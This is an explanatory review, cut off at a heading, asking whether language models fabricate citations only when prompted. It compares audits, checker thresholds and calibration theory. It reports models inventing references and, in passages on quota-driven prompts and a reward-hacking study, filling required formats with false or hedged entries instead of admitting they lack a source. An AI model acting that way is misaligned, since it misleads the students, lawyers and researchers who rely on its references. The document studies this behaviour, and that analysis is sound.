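# Do language models fabricate citations only when asked to cite?

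## What the question asks

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. Researchers, students and lawyers use these models to draft documents that need sources, and some of the references the models produce are to works that do not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that there were about 147,000 such references in four large collections of scientific papers for 2025.

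A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. The term does not cover citing a real work with wrong details or for a claim it does not support. Researchers disagree about what causes fabricated citations. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) audited ten models, found no citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for any, and concluded that asking for citations causes the fabrication. Others attribute it to the model. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly the result of ambiguous words and measures.

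### How a model writes a reference

A model works closed-book when it answers from what it learned in training, with no search and no supplied documents. It writes a reference the way it writes any other sentence, by choosing a likely continuation at each step, starting with a surname that is likely for the topic, then further names likely to follow that one, and a likely year, title and journal. If the reference appeared many times in the training text, the likeliest continuation is usually the true one, and the whole reference is correct. But if the reference was rare, the model still produces something likely at each step, and the result combines details from different works.

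In an example from *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It returned an article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The article does not exist. Two of the surnames appear on one real study, the opening of the title on another, and the journal's name on a third.

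Niimi then had the model produce 100 references on twenty topics in computer science and checked them by hand. Fifteen were right in every detail, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched nothing. Accuracy rose with the paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a proxy for how often its details appeared in the training text. At around 90 citations the model began to recall details rather than blend them, and above roughly 1,200 it reproduced the records nearly word for word. Titles and first authors became accurate at the lowest citation counts, co-authors and journal names needed about a thousand citations, and the year hardly improved. Niimi tested only one model with a small sample, but Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, also found that some parts of a reference were more accurate than others in 108,000 references from nine models.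 When they requested fifteen references at a time, no model got the authors right in more than about 13% of cases, while the best got the title right in 40%.

A false reference looks like a true one because both follow the same rigid template, which is easier to learn than the details that fill it. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe fabricated citations that combine real author names, plausible titles and prestigious venues into references to works that don't exist. A working link is weak evidence that a reference is real, since it may lead to a different paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and reports that 29% of them carried an identifier belonging to an unrelated paper.

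### How programs check references

Checking references by hand is slow, so the larger audits, which cover tens or hundreds of thousands of them, use programs. The program splits each reference into parts such as title, authors and year, searches one or more databases for similar records, and scores how closely the best candidate resembles the reference. The match threshold is the score above which the program counts the citation as matching a real work.

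Programs that check citations often use the same three databases. Crossref holds publishers' records for more than 140 million works registered with a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications (Abbonato, 2026, *CheckIfExist*). Semantic Scholar, maintained by the Allen Institute for AI, indexes over 200 million papers. OpenAlex combines records from Crossref, PubMed, arXiv and other sources, and covers open-access and non-English work better. None is complete, so most programs query several.

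The similarity of two titles is a number between 0 and 1. One common measure counts the fewest single-character changes that would turn one title into the other, divides by the length of the longer title, and subtracts the result from 1. Two fifty-character titles that differ by five changes therefore score 0.9. Naser's program compares whole words instead, and then combines three similarities into a score out of 100:

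score = 60 × (title similarity) + 20 × (author overlap) + 20 × (year agreement)

A citation is "confirmed" if it scores 80 or more and "probable" if it scores from 65 to 79. In the main results, Naser counts only confirmed citations as real.

Suppose a model cites an existing paper with the exact title, names two of its four authors correctly, and gives a year that earns no credit. The citation scores 60 points for the title and 10 for the authors, for a total of 70. It counts as real if the threshold is 65 and as fabricated if the threshold is 80. In both cases, the model cited a real work with wrong details.

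Cases like this one are common enough to change the results. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 65 reduces the share of citations Naser counts as fabricated from 33.5% to 11.8% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and from 45.3% to 16.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The share falls by more than half for seven of the ten models. Their ranking also changes, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 dropping from sixth place to last. Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations that scored between the two thresholds, and 71 were genuine. This suggests that the lower threshold gives a much more accurate count of fabricated citations, as defined above, and that the main figures are too high.

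Other programs use other rules, so the same reference can get different verdicts. One of Niimi's cases is a real 2021 paper, "Self-supervised learning: Generative or contrastive", which GPT-4.1 credited to five people who did not write it, in the wrong journal and with the date 2023. Naser's formula would give this reference about 60 points, which counts as fabricated at both thresholds. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, with a threshold of 0.9, and would accept it as valid. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, give the title a weight of 0.60, the authors 0.20, the year 0.15 and the venue 0.05. They accept a citation that scores 0.85 or more, call it fabricated below 0.60, and label anything in between "unresolved", as they would this one. The definition of a fabricated citation does not settle the case either, because the reference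 could be described as a real work badly cited or as a non-existent work under a borrowed title.

Programs also make mistakes. A reference may fail to match because the database lacks the work or because the program misread the entry. Human reviewers working with Xu and colleagues checked 2,530 references that their program had flagged in published conference papers and found 1,301 of them valid. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five public tools on 104 references, 71 of them sound, and the tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound ones. Some references also went unmatched before language models existed, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues count only the rise above that earlier level. False flags make up a smaller share of the total where fabrication is frequent. Of 400 model-written references that the *GhostCite* program rejected, 392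 were rightly rejected. Programs can also fail to identify fabricated citations. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 of their "unresolved" citations by hand and judged 16 to be fabricated.

Percentages from two studies that used different checkers are therefore not directly comparable. A difference between two prompts within one study is more trustworthy, because the same program judged both.

### The early studies

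The reference point for this literature is Walters and Wilder (2023), *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. In April 2023 they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers on subjects that first-year students might choose, such as the purpose of Stonehenge or the effects of Brexit. They then searched by hand for all 636 cited works, counting a work as real if they found one whose title and author both matched or nearly matched. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Only 2% of the fabricated articles named a journal that does not exist. Six earlier, smaller studies had found fabrication rates between 17% and 94%.

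The prompt told the model to include a bibliography of "at least 5 scholarly resources". Nearly all later studies also asked for references. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, told models to list five existing references on each of 200 topics. Chen and colleagues requested five, ten or fifteen, and Zhao, Tang and Qian requested five or eight. In October 2026, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, requested twenty for each of 1,000 papers. Their program verified 78.3% of the references when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort, though they warn that a publication may exist even if the program finds no match. All these studies measure how often requested citations are false, so they cannot show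 how often a model cites without being asked.

### Two quantities

For a given prompt, the citing rate is the share of a model's answers that contain at least one citation, and the fabrication rate is the share of the model's citations that are fabricated. The prompt may ask for citations, not mention them (a silent prompt), or tell the model not to cite (a prohibiting prompt).

What a reader meets on the page depends on volume as well as on accuracy:

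expected fabricated citations per answer = (average number of citations given) × (fabrication rate)

The average counts every answer, including those with no citations, so it falls when fewer answers cite anything. Here are three hypothetical cases of 100 answers each.

| Case | Answers that cite | Citations | Fabricated | Fabrication rate | Fabricated per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for five references | 100 | 500 | 100 | 20% | 1.0 |
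| Silent prompt, a few answers cite | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Silent prompt, no answer cites | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

From the first case to the second, fabricated citations become ten times rarer, but each citation becomes two and a half times as likely to be false. A reader who looks only at the last column will conclude that dropping the request nearly solved the problem, while one who looks only at the fabrication rate will conclude that the problem got worse.

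In the third case, the number of fabricated citations per answer is zero, which matters to people reading those answers. But the fabrication rate is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Writing "0%" in that cell would be a mistake, because it would mean that the model gave citations and all of them were genuine. An answer without citations doesn't show how many references the model would get right if it gave them.

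In Walters and Wilder's study, GPT-3.5 produced an average of 5.3 citations per paper and GPT-4 produced 9.9. Multiplying by the fabrication rates gives about 2.9 fabricated citations per paper for GPT-3.5 and 1.8 for GPT-4. The rate fell by two thirds, but the number of fabricated citations per paper fell by only about 40%, because GPT-4 gave nearly twice as many citations.

### What "intrinsic" can mean

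Naser sums up the audit by calling fabrication "an induced, not intrinsic, phenomenon". "Intrinsic" has at least three senses here, and the claim can be true in one and false in another.

Behaviour can be called intrinsic if it occurs without a request. Naser uses the word this way when asking whether fabrication is "an intrinsic tendency or a behavior induced by prompting". The word can also describe a stable disposition that shows only under some conditions, as glass is fragile even when nothing strikes it. In this second sense, a model that fabricates citations only on request could still have an intrinsic tendency to fabricate.

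The third sense is a technical one from research on hallucination, the field's term for plausible but unfounded output. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for such errors, call a hallucination intrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the input context, such as a summary that contradicts its source document. They call it extrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports the *HalluLens* definitions in the same way. Naser's account of *HalluLens* appears to swap them, calling inconsistency with training data intrinsic and deviation from the input extrinsic.

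Naser still classes closed-book fabrication as extrinsic, as the original definitions do, although under the swapped definitions it would more naturally count as intrinsic. The slip does not affect the audit's data, but it makes the conclusion easy to misread, because "extrinsic" in the technical sense does not imply an outside cause. Bang and colleagues trace extrinsic hallucination to the model's limits in absorbing its training data and recognising where its knowledge ends. The technical label therefore does not establish whether the request or the model is responsible, so the dispute has to be about the first two senses.

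There are three possible positions. On the request view, asking a model to cite causes it to fabricate citations, so it fabricates none without such a request. On the model view, fabrication comes from what the model has learned and how its developers trained it, and prompts only reveal it. On the joint view, the prompt and the model together cause fabrication, and one cannot generally say how much each contributes.

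## The view that the request to cite causes fabrication

The request view rests on a comparison between what models do when a prompt asks for references and what they do when it doesn't. Naser's argument has two premises:

1. When a prompt asks for references, models fabricate some of them.
2. When a prompt does not ask, models give no references, and so no fabricated ones.

Naser concludes that the request causes the fabrication. He also recommends that people focus on how they word their requests, check the results, and not rely only on changes to the models.

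The reasoning is that of a controlled experiment. If fabricated citations disappear when the request to cite is removed, then the request caused them. This inference holds only if nothing else changes along with the request.

Defenders of the request view can accept that some models fabricate more than others. Naser suggests that the differences come from the models' training data and from the later tuning that shapes how they respond to requests. On the request view, these differences affect how many false references a model produces when asked to cite, but no model produces them without such a request.

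### The design of the audit

Naser's audit, published in February 2026, tested ten models from six developers without search, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek's V3.1. Naser left out reasoning models and the developers' largest models, so the results describe small and mid-sized models. The 101 topics came from structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedical research, and artificial intelligence. They included the seismic retrofit of masonry buildings and the early detection of cancer from blood samples.

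Each model worked under three conditions.

| Condition | Task | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | List at least eight papers on a topic from memory | 6,060 |
| Supplied list | Choose the five most relevant papers from a list | 6,060 |
| No request | Explain the topic without references | 3,030 |

Naser reports 15,150 answers in total, including 3,030 given without a request to cite. The other two counts follow from the design. For free recall, each model answered two versions of the question three times on every topic, one asking for "seminal" papers and the other for "recent" ones. That makes 6,060 answers, which leaves another 6,060 for the supplied lists.

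In free recall, a standing instruction described the task as helping to compile a literature review and ended with "Only cite papers you are confident exist. List at least 8 papers." A model confident of fewer than eight papers must either return a short list or add papers it is unsure of, so this condition tests the effect of a quota as well as a request. The supplied-list prompts instructed the model to add nothing of its own. The no-request prompts explicitly prohibited citations rather than leaving them unmentioned, and none of the resulting answers contained one.

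### How many of the citations were fabricated

A program extracted 69,557 citations from the answers and scored each out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title. It measures the similarity of two titles by dividing the number of different words they share by the number of different words across both. This penalises shortened titles heavily. Suppose a paper's title has twelve different words, and a model gives only the first six, along with the right authors and year. The title similarity is 0.5, which earns 30 points, and the authors and year add 40. The total of 70 is below the strict threshold of 80, so the citation counts as hallucinated in the main results, although a reader could still find the paper.

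At the strict threshold, the share of citations counted as hallucinated ranges from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. At the looser threshold of 65, the range is 9.3% to 23.8%. Pooled across the models, the share is 41.7% at the strict threshold and 17.4% at the looser one.

The difference is almost 17,000 citations, or 58.3% of those the strict count treats as hallucinated. Naser labels this group "probable real". Another 31% are "near misses" with scores from 50 to 64, which could be badly garbled references to real papers or false ones assembled from real parts. Only 6%, about 1,740 references, scored below 30, where Naser sees no detectable resemblance to any indexed publication. They make up 2.5% of everything the models cited.

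Naser's web search also allows a rough estimate of the true fabrication rate. Besides 71 of 75 citations between the thresholds, it confirmed all 75 sampled citations that had scored 80 or more and 8 of 75 that had scored below 65. If the proportions in each group hold across all 69,557 citations, and every citation that the search failed to confirm was fabricated, the overall rate is about 17%. The samples are small and a language model did the checking, but 17% is still a better estimate than 41.7%. It amounts to nearly 12,000 fabricated citations, so the first premise of the argument still holds.

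Naser describes the main rates as conservative, which usually means that the true rates are at least as high. Here the errors inflate the rates, as Naser acknowledges in the section on limitations by calling the rates upper bounds. Naser also writes that the three most accurate models keep their positions at either threshold, but in the article's figures GPT-5-nano drops from second place to fifth.

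### Rates that do not fit together

A more serious problem is that the rates for the two versions of the free-recall question are inconsistent with the overall rate. Naser reports that 74.1% of citations were hallucinated when the prompt asked for recent papers and 55.0% when it asked for seminal ones. An average of these two figures must lie between them, however many citations are in each group, but the overall rate is 41.7%.

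The overall figure must therefore include citations from another condition, most likely the supplied lists. The program counted 29,028 citations as hallucinated. Even if all of them came from free recall, at the lower rate of 55.0%, free recall would account for at most about 52,800 citations. At least 16,800 more, roughly a quarter of the total, would have to come from elsewhere. The supplied-list prompts could provide that many, since 6,060 answers with five papers each would contain 30,300 citations. The figures would then fit if about 12% of the citations from the lists failed to match a database record, which is plausible for a program this strict.

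The statistical test points in a different direction. Naser reports a chi-squared value of 917.6 for the difference between the two versions, and an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.115. In a comparison of two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, the effect size is the square root of chi-squared divided by the number of cases:

number of cases = 917.6 ÷ 0.115² ≈ 69,400

That is almost exactly the full set of citations. But if the test covered the full set, the two rates should average 41.7%. Either at least one published number is wrong, or the effect size was calculated with the wrong total. Naser does not break the results down by condition, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

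If the totals include the supplied lists, each model's rate mixes recalling references with copying them and understates how often the model fails when working from memory. A supplied-list prompt is also a request to cite, so if models rarely fabricate when given the references, a request alone is not enough to cause fabrication. The model must also lack the references it needs. Naser collected the answers that could settle this but reports no separate rate for supplied-list prompts.

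### Prompt sensitivity

Naser also describes citation hallucination as "entirely prompt-sensitive". The term comes from *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025), which proposes two measures to separate the influence of prompts from that of models. Prompt sensitivity is the average distance between a model's hallucination rate under each prompt and its mean rate across prompts. Model variability is the average distance between each model's rate and the mean across models, with the prompt held fixed. Anh-Hoang and colleagues call a value high if it exceeds the median in their data, 0.079 for prompt sensitivity and 0.057 for model variability. When both are high, they class the hallucinations as mixed in origin.

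The audit's strict rates give high prompt sensitivity and high model variability. With two prompts, prompt sensitivity is half the gap between their rates, so the reported gap of 19.1 points gives about 0.096. The ten models' rates lie an average of 12 points from their mean, so model variability is 0.12, about twice the cutoff. Under the framework that Naser cites, this is fabrication of mixed origin. The looser threshold reduces model variability to about 0.034, below the cutoff, so the classification depends partly on which threshold the program uses. The cutoffs come from other models and tasks, so they are only a rough guide here.

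These numbers support "entirely" only if the no-request condition counts as a rate of zero. That is valid for the share of answers containing a fabricated citation, but not for the fabrication rate, which is undefined when there are no citations.

### Changing the prompt and nothing else

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the request view. Naboulsi put 900 questions on US federal case law, science and medicine to twelve open-weights models, whose trained parameters are public. Nine had undergone post-training, the further training that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant that follows instructions. Each model answered every question several times under different prompts. One prompt contained only the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations.

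Asking the post-trained models for citations raised the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. The model, the question and the method of choosing words were the same with and without the request, so the difference must come from the prompt.

A request for citations might also make a model write more, which would give it more room for mistakes. Naboulsi tested this with a prompt that asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs and did not mention sources. That prompt produced fabricated citations in about 45% of answers, 28 points below the rate for the prompt that asked for citations. Length therefore explains only a small part of the rise in fabrication.

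The number of citations probably explains more of it. An answer counts as fabricated if it contains any fabricated citation, so an answer with more citations has more chances to fail. If each citation had an independent 30% chance of being fabricated, 30% of answers with one citation would count as fabricated, compared with 51% of answers with two. Across all twelve models, the request to cite raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. Naboulsi later added three models and measured how much more the request raised the odds of fabrication in post-trained models than in models without post-training. The ratio was 6.75, and it fell to 2.28 after adjusting for the number of citations. Naboulsi warns that this adjustment cannot cleanly separate the effect of the number of citations from that of the request, because the request itself changes how many citations a model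 gives. The experiment shows that asking for citations leads to more answers with fabricated ones, but it does not show how much less reliable each citation becomes.

The size of the effect also depends on how the citations were checked. A language model with web access judged the citations that databases had not confirmed. When Naboulsi checked a sample by hand, about a fifth of the citations the model had labelled fabricated were not fabricated. Naboulsi's originally registered procedure, which accepted every database match without further review, gave a rise from 31.7% to 57.2%. The increase is large under both procedures.

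Two other results fit poorly with the view that the request causes fabrication. About a third of the post-trained models' answers contained a fabricated citation even without the added request, though Naboulsi describes many of the questions as themselves asking for existing works, so they could still have invited a reference. The request also didn't have the same effect on every model. In three of the four models without post-training, it lowered the share of answers with fabricated citations, mostly because those models stopped citing.

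### Does the request create an error or change its form?

If requests to cite cause fabrication, stricter requests might cause more of it. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) found that stricter citation requirements went with higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references. They automatically checked the references in 36 academic-style documents from four systems (Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot) against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Some of these references may not be fabricated, since an inconsistent reference may be to a real work with wrong details. The sample is also small, at an average of nine documents per system.

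Davis and Mahmoud also found that when prompts placed no constraints on citation, the documents more often contained unsupported conceptual claims instead of fabricated citations. This complicates the view that the request to cite causes fabrication.

On one view, the request to cite causes the fabrication. Suppose a model can correctly explain how engineers predict fatigue in welded steel but cannot recall who published the method. It gives a sound explanation when asked only for that, but adds a nonexistent paper to the same explanation when also asked for a citation. On this view, leaving out the request would prevent the error.

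On the other reading, the request only changes the form of the error. A model that has the wrong figure for the stress at which a weld fails will give that figure whether or not it is asked for sources, but when asked, it also attributes the figure to a non-existent paper. Dropping the request may make matters worse, because a reader can search for the cited paper and find that it doesn't exist, while an unsourced claim gives them no reference to look up.

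Both things can happen, even within one answer. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to check both the claims and the references in answers given with and without a request for citations, and compare the total number of errors. Naser searched the 3,030 explanations for citations but did not check whether their content was true. The pattern Davis and Mahmoud describe fits the second reading better, but a shift from one kind of error to another does not show that the total stayed the same.

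A medical experiment shows how much the form of an error can depend on what the prompt asks for. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test in which three models had to support every clinical claim with a PMID, the number that identifies a paper in the PubMed database. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 different PMIDs. Of these, 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 15.3% were clinically relevant. The relevant share was 11.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10.4% for DeepSeek-V3.

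These are mostly real papers cited for claims they do not support, so they are not fabricated citations. But that may be because the citations are PubMed numbers. PubMed assigns its numbers in sequence, so a guessed number will usually belong to some paper, whereas a guessed title usually belongs to none. The same gap in a model's memory could produce a non-existent paper when the prompt asks for a title and an irrelevant one when it asks for a number. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* concludes that the problem is an intrinsic limitation of what a model stores in its parameters and that better prompts will not fix it. Naser concludes the opposite, though both start from what models do when told to cite.

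A model that lacks a reference can also say so, which is not an error. If a demand for references leads it to give a false one instead, the demand has created an error, which supports the view that the request causes fabrication. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes how a demand for an exact number of references, combined with strict scoring, can lead a model to fill the required format with hedged entries of little substance instead of giving none and expressing uncertainty.

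### What the remedy can achieve

If asking for citations causes fabrication, people who don't need references can avoid fabricated ones by not asking, but a student who needs a bibliography still has to ask. For such cases, Naser proposes filters that need no database. Titles cited by only one of the ten models matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles cited by three or more. When a single model was given the same question three times, citations that appeared in at least two runs matched a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared once.

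Both filters discard some genuine references, especially to little-known works that only one model recalls. Agreement between models may also be less informative than it looks. If the figures include answers for which the models were given lists of papers, all ten models were choosing from the same lists and would often agree on real works without remembering them.

Naser attributes the filters' success to what the models have learned. A real reference recurs because the training text fixes its details, while a fabricated one varies because no text does so. This explanation fits the evidence well, but it makes the accuracy of a requested citation depend on the model's memory. The request view by itself doesn't explain why one requested citation is true and another false.

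## The view that fabrication is a property of the model

On this view, true and false citations both come from the model's training. Niimi describes verbatim recall and fabrication as opposite outcomes of the same learning process.

A model that lacks a true reference could give none, so defenders of this view have to explain both why models lack so many references and why they produce false ones rather than giving none.

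### Thirteen models and one prompt

The main experimental evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who gave the same prompt to thirteen models from thirteen developers in each of 40 fields of computer science, asking for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time. They ran every combination with online search and step-by-step reasoning both on, and again with both off. Each model was supposed to produce 28,800 references, but some models often broke the required format, and the program could extract only 331,809 in total. It found no sufficiently similar title for 166,876 of them, or 50.3%.

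| Model | Fabricated, overall | Search and reasoning off | Search and reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
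| ERNIE 4.5 | 71.9% | 75.8% | 68.1% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 78.6% | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% | 95.3% | 94.6% |

These models date from December 2024 to September 2025, so the rates do not describe current models. But the rates differed widely for the same request. DeepSeek's model fabricated about one reference in seven, and Tencent's Hunyuan fabricated about nineteen in twenty. The checker compared only titles, so wrong authors or dates cannot explain the difference.

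The models also repeated genuine references much more often than fabricated ones. Xu and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of different titles by the number of citations and subtracting the result from 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.51 for genuine references and 0.04 for fabricated ones, which means that 100 genuine citations contained about 49 different titles, while 100 fabricated ones contained about 96. Naser's repeated runs showed the same pattern.

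Naser's comparison of the ten models also gives this view some support. The effect size is 0.236 for differences between models, about twice the 0.115 for asking for seminal rather than recent papers. However, the smaller number comes from the comparison whose published figures are inconsistent, and both prompts asked for references.

Xu and colleagues found that neither the search and reasoning settings nor the number of references requested had a consistent effect across models. They conclude that fabrication comes from a fundamental limit in the models' bibliographic knowledge, not from how they are prompted.

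### Could the experiment have detected an effect of the prompt?

The first half of that conclusion has good support, but the second half does not. Xu and colleagues used one standard prompt, changing only the field, the example paper and the number of references. Their study can therefore show that the choice of model matters, but it cannot rule out an effect of the prompt.

The prompt also set a stricter quota than Naser's. It required exactly the stated number of references, prohibited an empty list, and allowed "no explanations, no additional text, no apologies", so a model could not report that it had run out of real papers. It also called for "realistic and credible references", which could describe convincing fabrications. Under these conditions, the fabrication rate shows how far the required number exceeds what a model can recall. The rate is therefore a reasonable way to compare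 the models' knowledge, but a poor guide to how often they would fabricate if they were allowed to stop early.

Niimi (2025) noticed the same problem in a similar experiment, reported in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*. GPT-4.1 had to return five papers as structured data with no explanation, which Niimi says effectively ruled out "I don't know" as an answer. The model could leave uncertain fields blank, but the prompt did not explicitly allow it to return fewer papers.

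The results from changing the search and reasoning settings are weak evidence that prompts don't matter. Working online search should help a model find real papers, yet the fabrication rates of ten models moved by less than 3.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues controlled both settings through an outside service and warn that its switches may not have activated the developers' own tools. If the switches did little, we can learn little from the stable rates about how search or reasoning affects fabrication.

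The effect varies between models, but it can be large. With search and reasoning both on, GPT-5's fabrication rate rose by 16 percentage points, while that of Baidu's ERNIE fell by almost 8. The largest rise, 19 points for ByteDance's UI-TARS, is harder to interpret. The published rates imply that only about 15% of its usable citations came from the runs with both on, so the rise may partly reflect which answers the program could read. GPT-5's citations split almost evenly between the two sets of runs, so this problem does not affect its rise.

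There is also direct evidence that the prompt affected the results. In the field of artificial intelligence, the program rejected every reference from Grok 4 Fast. When Xu and colleagues checked by hand, they found that the model had assembled most of them from example papers in the prompt, which they describe as overfitting to the prompt. A prompt without those examples could not have produced the same false references.

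The examples may also have increased the number of genuine references. In most fields, the genuine paper that the models cited most often was famous, such as the U-Net paper in computer vision. In networking, it was a specialised paper on traffic engineering for satellite networks, which appeared 138 times. Models working from memory would be unlikely to cite such a paper so often. The prompt named a representative paper for each field, and the models most likely copied this one from it. If so, the fabrication rates depend partly on how the models used the examples, as well as on what they had learned.

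Models still differ in how often they fabricate citations. Xu and colleagues varied the model much more than the wording of the prompt, so they could measure the effect of the model but not of the wording.

### Why training can make errors unavoidable

The theoretical case for the model view begins with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proves that a model trained only on true statements can predict text very well and still have to generate false statements.

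The proof depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast gave a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to the statements a model generates. If a calibrated model generates each statement in a group with the same probability, that probability equals the average frequency of those statements in the kind of text the model learned from. Pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to produce calibrated models because it rewards accurate prediction. If a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would improve its predictions.

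The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Sums are not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to new numbers. Kalai and Vempala assume that every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, and that the model generates text without a prompt.

The next step is to estimate how many facts the training data lack. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, 20 of which belong to species recorded only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The same method works for facts. If 20% of the training documents state a fact that appears nowhere else in the data, about 20% of new documents from the same source will state a fact missing from the data.

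A calibrated model has to reproduce this pattern, so about 20% of the factual claims it generates will be absent from its training data. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model cannot distinguish true unseen claims from plausible false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true.

In its simplest form, the bound is:

share of generated statements that are false ≥ S − M − 300 × (T ÷ F) − 7 ÷ √n

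Here S is the share of training documents whose fact appears only once, M measures how far the model is from calibration, T is the number of true facts, F is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The bound holds with at least 99% probability if no unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

Suppose a model learns from a million documents about people's lunches, and 200,000 of them state a fact that appears only once. S is then 0.2. If there are 100,000 plausible falsehoods for every true fact, the third term is 0.003, and the last term is 0.007. For a perfectly calibrated model, M is zero:

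0.2 − 0 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.19

At least 19% of the model's statements about lunch will be false. A program that only repeated its training documents would avoid these errors, but it would assign zero probability to the 20% of new documents that state something unseen. Its miscalibration, M, would then be at least about 0.2, and the lower bound on its errors would fall to zero. A developer can therefore reduce the errors by giving up some calibration.

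Experiments on small artificial datasets agree with the theorem. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes simulations by Miao and Kearns in which varying the novelty of the training set changed the amount of hallucination as predicted. But in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the strength of the relationship varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining which kinds of fact lead to hallucination than for calculating a particular model's error rate.

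### Why the theorem does not cover most references

Kalai and Vempala say the theorem gives no statistical reason to expect fabricated references, because most references appear in the training data more than once. If it did apply to references, it would be strong evidence against the request view. The theorem involves no prompt, so a calibrated model would have to fabricate some references even when nobody had asked it anything.

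Researchers publish their work to make it known, so even a paper that nobody cites often appears on its authors' CVs, their institutions' websites and in several indexes. The main exception is very recent work, which has not had time to spread. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that fabrication is more common among references with recent dates.

Suppose only 1% of the million documents in the example gave a reference that appeared nowhere else. The calculation would then give 0.01 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0, so the theorem would not require any false references. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, in general, the theorem shows errors are unavoidable only when the share of unseen facts exceeds the error terms. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated procedure whose rate of false statements is no higher than the share of facts seen once. If that share were 1%, good calibration alone could therefore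 not explain why even the best model in *GhostCite* fabricated 14% of its references.

Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another cause. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters also have to store everything else it learned. A reference can therefore appear many times in the training text without the model retaining it.

Niimi's results fit this explanation. The threshold for recalling details, around 90 citations, is far above the single appearance that matters in the theorem. In Niimi's earlier report, citation count correlated strongly with accuracy (0.75) among the 81 references that matched a real paper.

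Another of Niimi's comparisons is less convincing. References above the median of 818 citations scored an average of 1.245 out of 2 for accuracy, and those below it scored 0.725. But the comparison covers all 100 references, including 19 to papers that don't exist. If Niimi gave these a citation count of zero, they all fell into the lower group and reduced its score. Based on the reported averages, the lower group would score about 1.16 without them, which nearly removes the difference. The correlation avoids this problem by leaving out the non-existent papers, but it therefore covers only wrong details in references to real works, and so supports the link between training frequency and fabricated citations indirectly.

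### Telling real references from false ones

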